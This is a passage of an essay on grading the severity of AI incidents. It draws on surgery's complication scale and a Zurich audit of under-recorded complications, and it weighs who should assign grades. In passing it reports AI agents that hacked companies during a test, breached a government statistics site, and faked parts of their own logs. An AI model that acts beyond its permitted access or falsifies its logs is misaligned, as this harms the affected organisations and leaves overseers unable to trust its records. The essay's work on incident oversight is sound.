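Wide use therefore came first, and formal consensus followed 18 years later. Anyone with a workable AI scale could publish it and start grading without waiting for governments to agree. The comparison is weaker for reporting laws, because a surgeon can adopt a scale for a single paper without anyone's permission, while a law needs a definition that binds every company from the day it takes effect.

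Surgeons have also adopted the scale less fully than the citations suggest. In 2009 about half of the studies that used it reported a shortened form. In the 2024 review, only 335 of the published trials, about a third, gave results for every grade and subdivision. Readers cannot compare the number of patients with organ failure in two trials if one reports only "grade III or higher". An AI database that adopted a shared scale should publish the count at every level, even when it is zero.

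### The complications that nobody wrote down

At University Hospital Zurich, residents (doctors training as surgeons) entered each complication and its grade in a database. In *Quality Assessment in Surgery*, Dindo, Hahnloser and Clavien (2010) tested how reliable these entries were. For three months, a specially trained nurse who took no part in the patients' care checked the records of 305 patients without the residents' knowledge. The researchers then showed each resident the results and held a compulsory course on the scale and the importance of recording complications. After the course, the nurse checked the records of another 447 patients over three months, and the residents knew about these checks.

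| Grade | First period: complications | First period: not recorded | Second period: complications | Second period: not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 117 | 110 (94%) | 245 | 219 (89%) |
| II | 56 | 30 (54%) | 65 | 38 (58%) |
| III | 31 | 22 (71%) | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| IV | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| V (death) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 206 | 164 (80%) | 347 | 272 (78%) |

The residents gave the correct grade to 97% of the complications they recorded, so better definitions would have made little difference. Even the death in the first period was missing from the records, although death is the grade that surgeons agree on most closely.

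Teaching residents had little effect, even though they knew somebody was checking. For grade II and above, the share of missing complications fell from 61% to 52%, a drop that could be due to chance. Senior residents did no better than junior ones. The course was a single session, so longer training might have helped more, though Dindo and colleagues doubt it.

The gaps also distorted the mix of grades. In the first period, 57% of the actual complications were grade I, compared with 17% of those in the database, so the average recorded grade overstated how severe the typical complication was. The database also understated how often complications occurred, showing about 14 per 100 patients when there were really 68. A hospital with the same true rate that recorded every complication would have looked almost five times as dangerous.

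Dindo's team suggest several reasons for the incomplete records, none of which they tested. Recording takes time, and limits on working hours force doctors to hand over to one another, which can lose information. Nobody rewarded complete records or penalised poor ones, and a full record might have exposed a surgeon's own bad results.

Zurich was probably not unusual. Dindo's team surveyed 604 European centres, and 87 of the 108 that replied said they routinely recorded all their complications. Residents or junior staff did the recording at about three-quarters of those 87. The low response rate makes the survey weak evidence about Europe as a whole, but an American comparison had a similar result, with physicians missing three in four complications and half the deaths that appeared in a national programme's data.

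That programme uses dedicated, trained nurses, and Dindo's team recommend the same approach, with regular audits. The main drawback is the price, which was about $100,000 a year for each participating hospital.

### Why AI providers may record even less

Like the residents, an AI provider's staff usually see a failure first and decide whether to write it down. But the provider has more to lose, because a high grade can lead to a legal duty to report, a fine or bad publicity. Hoefer adds that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

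Fischer and Presta describe several slow or reluctant disclosures. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI eventually told the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare statistics site by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

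These are only the known cases. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of failures they record, because no one has published an audit like the one in Zurich. An auditor could draw 1,000 agent runs at random, search them for failures and compare the results with the company's own incident list. If the auditor found 25 failures and the list contained five of them, the recording rate would be 20%. A random sample would contain few severe failures, so the auditor should also check runs that set off an alarm or that users complained about.

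This works only if the logs are complete, and the voluntary American guidance on control incidents should help. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, calls for tamper-resistant logs. Its ten practices run from preparing for incidents to reporting them, and include checking that monitoring systems work, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

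The ten practices do not include grading severity, but they would still help graders by producing better evidence, as long as companies follow them and let someone else see the results.

GovAI's proposals would make parts of this compulsory. GovAI recommends that laws specify what data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trialling "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for what they disclose. This addresses the incentive that a training course in Zurich left unchanged. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could avoid responsibility for serious harm by reporting it promptly.

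Some harms, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, never appear in a provider's logs. CSET therefore proposes letting the public report incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reports from companies.

### Who should assign the grade

The people with the best access to the facts tend to have the strongest reasons to prefer a particular grade.

| Grader | What they can see | What could influence the grade |
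|---|---|---|
| Provider | Logs, alerts and internal tests, but not always the harm to outsiders | A low grade avoids legal duties, lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Database editors | News stories, court filings and other public documents | Little to gain from any one grade, but journalists choose which facts to publish |
| Regulator | Reports that companies must file, and answers to its questions | A high grade creates work, while a low one may look negligent later |
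| Independent evaluator | Internal records and staff, within limits the company agrees to | The evaluator needs the company's continued cooperation |

Providers already make judgements of this kind in private. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes escalation thresholds in its incident response plans, while the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. A provider needs such thresholds to decide whom to alert urgently, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies because each company can set its own.

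An embedded evaluator is the closest equivalent to the Zurich nurse. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It likens them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

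OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has a presence at both companies, so it could use one manual to grade incidents at two competitors from their internal records. Surgery seldom had that opportunity. METR would need permission to read the incident records as well as to test the models, and its graders should not know what grade the company had chosen.

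These evaluators are less independent than a regulator because their access depends on a voluntary agreement that a company could decline to renew. An evaluator who expects this may hesitate to give a borderline case the more severe grade. A law guaranteeing access would reduce the pressure. So would requiring two organisations to grade a sample of the same incidents, since a lenient evaluator would then stand out.

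When OpenAI let METR and others investigate the Hugging Face breach, the investigators discovered that the agents had faked parts of their logs. But GovAI points out that these voluntary investigations had a limited scope and left important questions unanswered. EU law does not require an independent investigation after a serious incident, and it does not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

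GovAI would require independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, and CSET wants a permanent agency to investigate significant ones. Under both proposals, someone must grade severity before an investigation starts. If the provider does the grading, it also decides whether anyone will check the grade.

It would be better for the provider to supply the facts and somebody else to assign the grade. Within days of an incident, the provider would answer factual questions, such as whether a model acted on a system outside the test and whether anyone needed medical treatment. Certain answers would automatically trigger an investigation. Two graders at the regulator or an independent evaluator would set a provisional grade, which the provider could publicly object to but not change. Database editors would grade public incidents from the published record and revise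 those grades when an investigator's report came out.

Having outsiders grade incidents would cost more than letting companies grade their own. The regulator could save money by having outsiders grade only the incidents near or above a reporting threshold, plus a random sample of those the companies called trivial. If the sample contained many serious cases, the regulator would know to look at more.

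### What 272 experts agreed on

Graders also need definitions that enough people accept. The largest recent attempt to organise expert opinion on the severity of harm from AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts run over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

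The experts judged 24 broad risks, such as false information or the concentration of power, rather than grading incidents. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each of five severity levels by 2030. The levels drew on CSET's work and on Mylius's scale for the MIT tracker. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion or damage to society on a similar scale.

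The study shows that hundreds of experts will use a common severity scale, but it is weaker evidence that they agree about severity. The average scores of the five most severe risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, too close to rank them meaningfully. When the experts listed the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

Saeri and colleagues did measure consensus on a related question: how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. They counted a consensus when 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable", even though the rule accepted three of the five possible answers in the middle of the scale and only two at the top. Surgeons also have difficulty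 agreeing on middle grades, and an AI manual will need the most examples for those grades.

The definitions of the levels also caused problems. As the paper summarises them, "severe" financial harm ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm begins above $100 billion, which leaves no level for a loss of $50 billion. Saeri's team also doubt that the levels match across types of harm. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which counted as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

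A similar panel could set the weights of an AI index or rule on difficult cases. Its members could each grade 20 incident files alone in the first round, discuss their disagreements in the second, and vote on a rule for each disagreement in the third. Only the first-round grades would measure reliability.

### Changing the scale without losing the record

One objection to a shared scale is that it would fix definitions while AI systems are still changing quickly. In July 2025, there was still no consensus on what an AI incident was, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Fifteen months later, the American agencies introduced the "control incident" as a new category. They expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out their advice. A scale that everyone adopted in 2025 might have had no good place for control incidents,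 and companies that had built their reporting around it would have had a reason to resist changing it.

Surgeons revised their scale in 2004. Since then they have kept the main grades and clarified many of the details through rulings on new questions, so a trial from 2024 is still roughly comparable with one from 2006.

The reply is only partly convincing for AI. Twelve years passed between the first two versions of the surgical scale, and fifteen between the 2009 review and the latest rulings. General anaesthesia meant much the same thing throughout, whereas AI agents can now do things that few incident databases had to cover in 2021. An AI scale would need a review at least every year, and a small group with the authority to issue rulings between reviews.

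Another reason to keep the harm grade separate from the mark for the danger an event revealed is that the danger mark will need revising more often, because it depends on what systems can do and which safeguards exist. The harm grade should need few changes, since deaths, hospital stays and financial losses mean the same whatever kind of system led to them.

Editors should publish every grade with the version of the manual used to assign it. They could also keep a fixed set of 100 old incidents and regrade them whenever the rules change. If 20 of them were serious under the old version and 26 are serious under the new one, a 30% rise in the next year's count of serious incidents could come entirely from the rule change.
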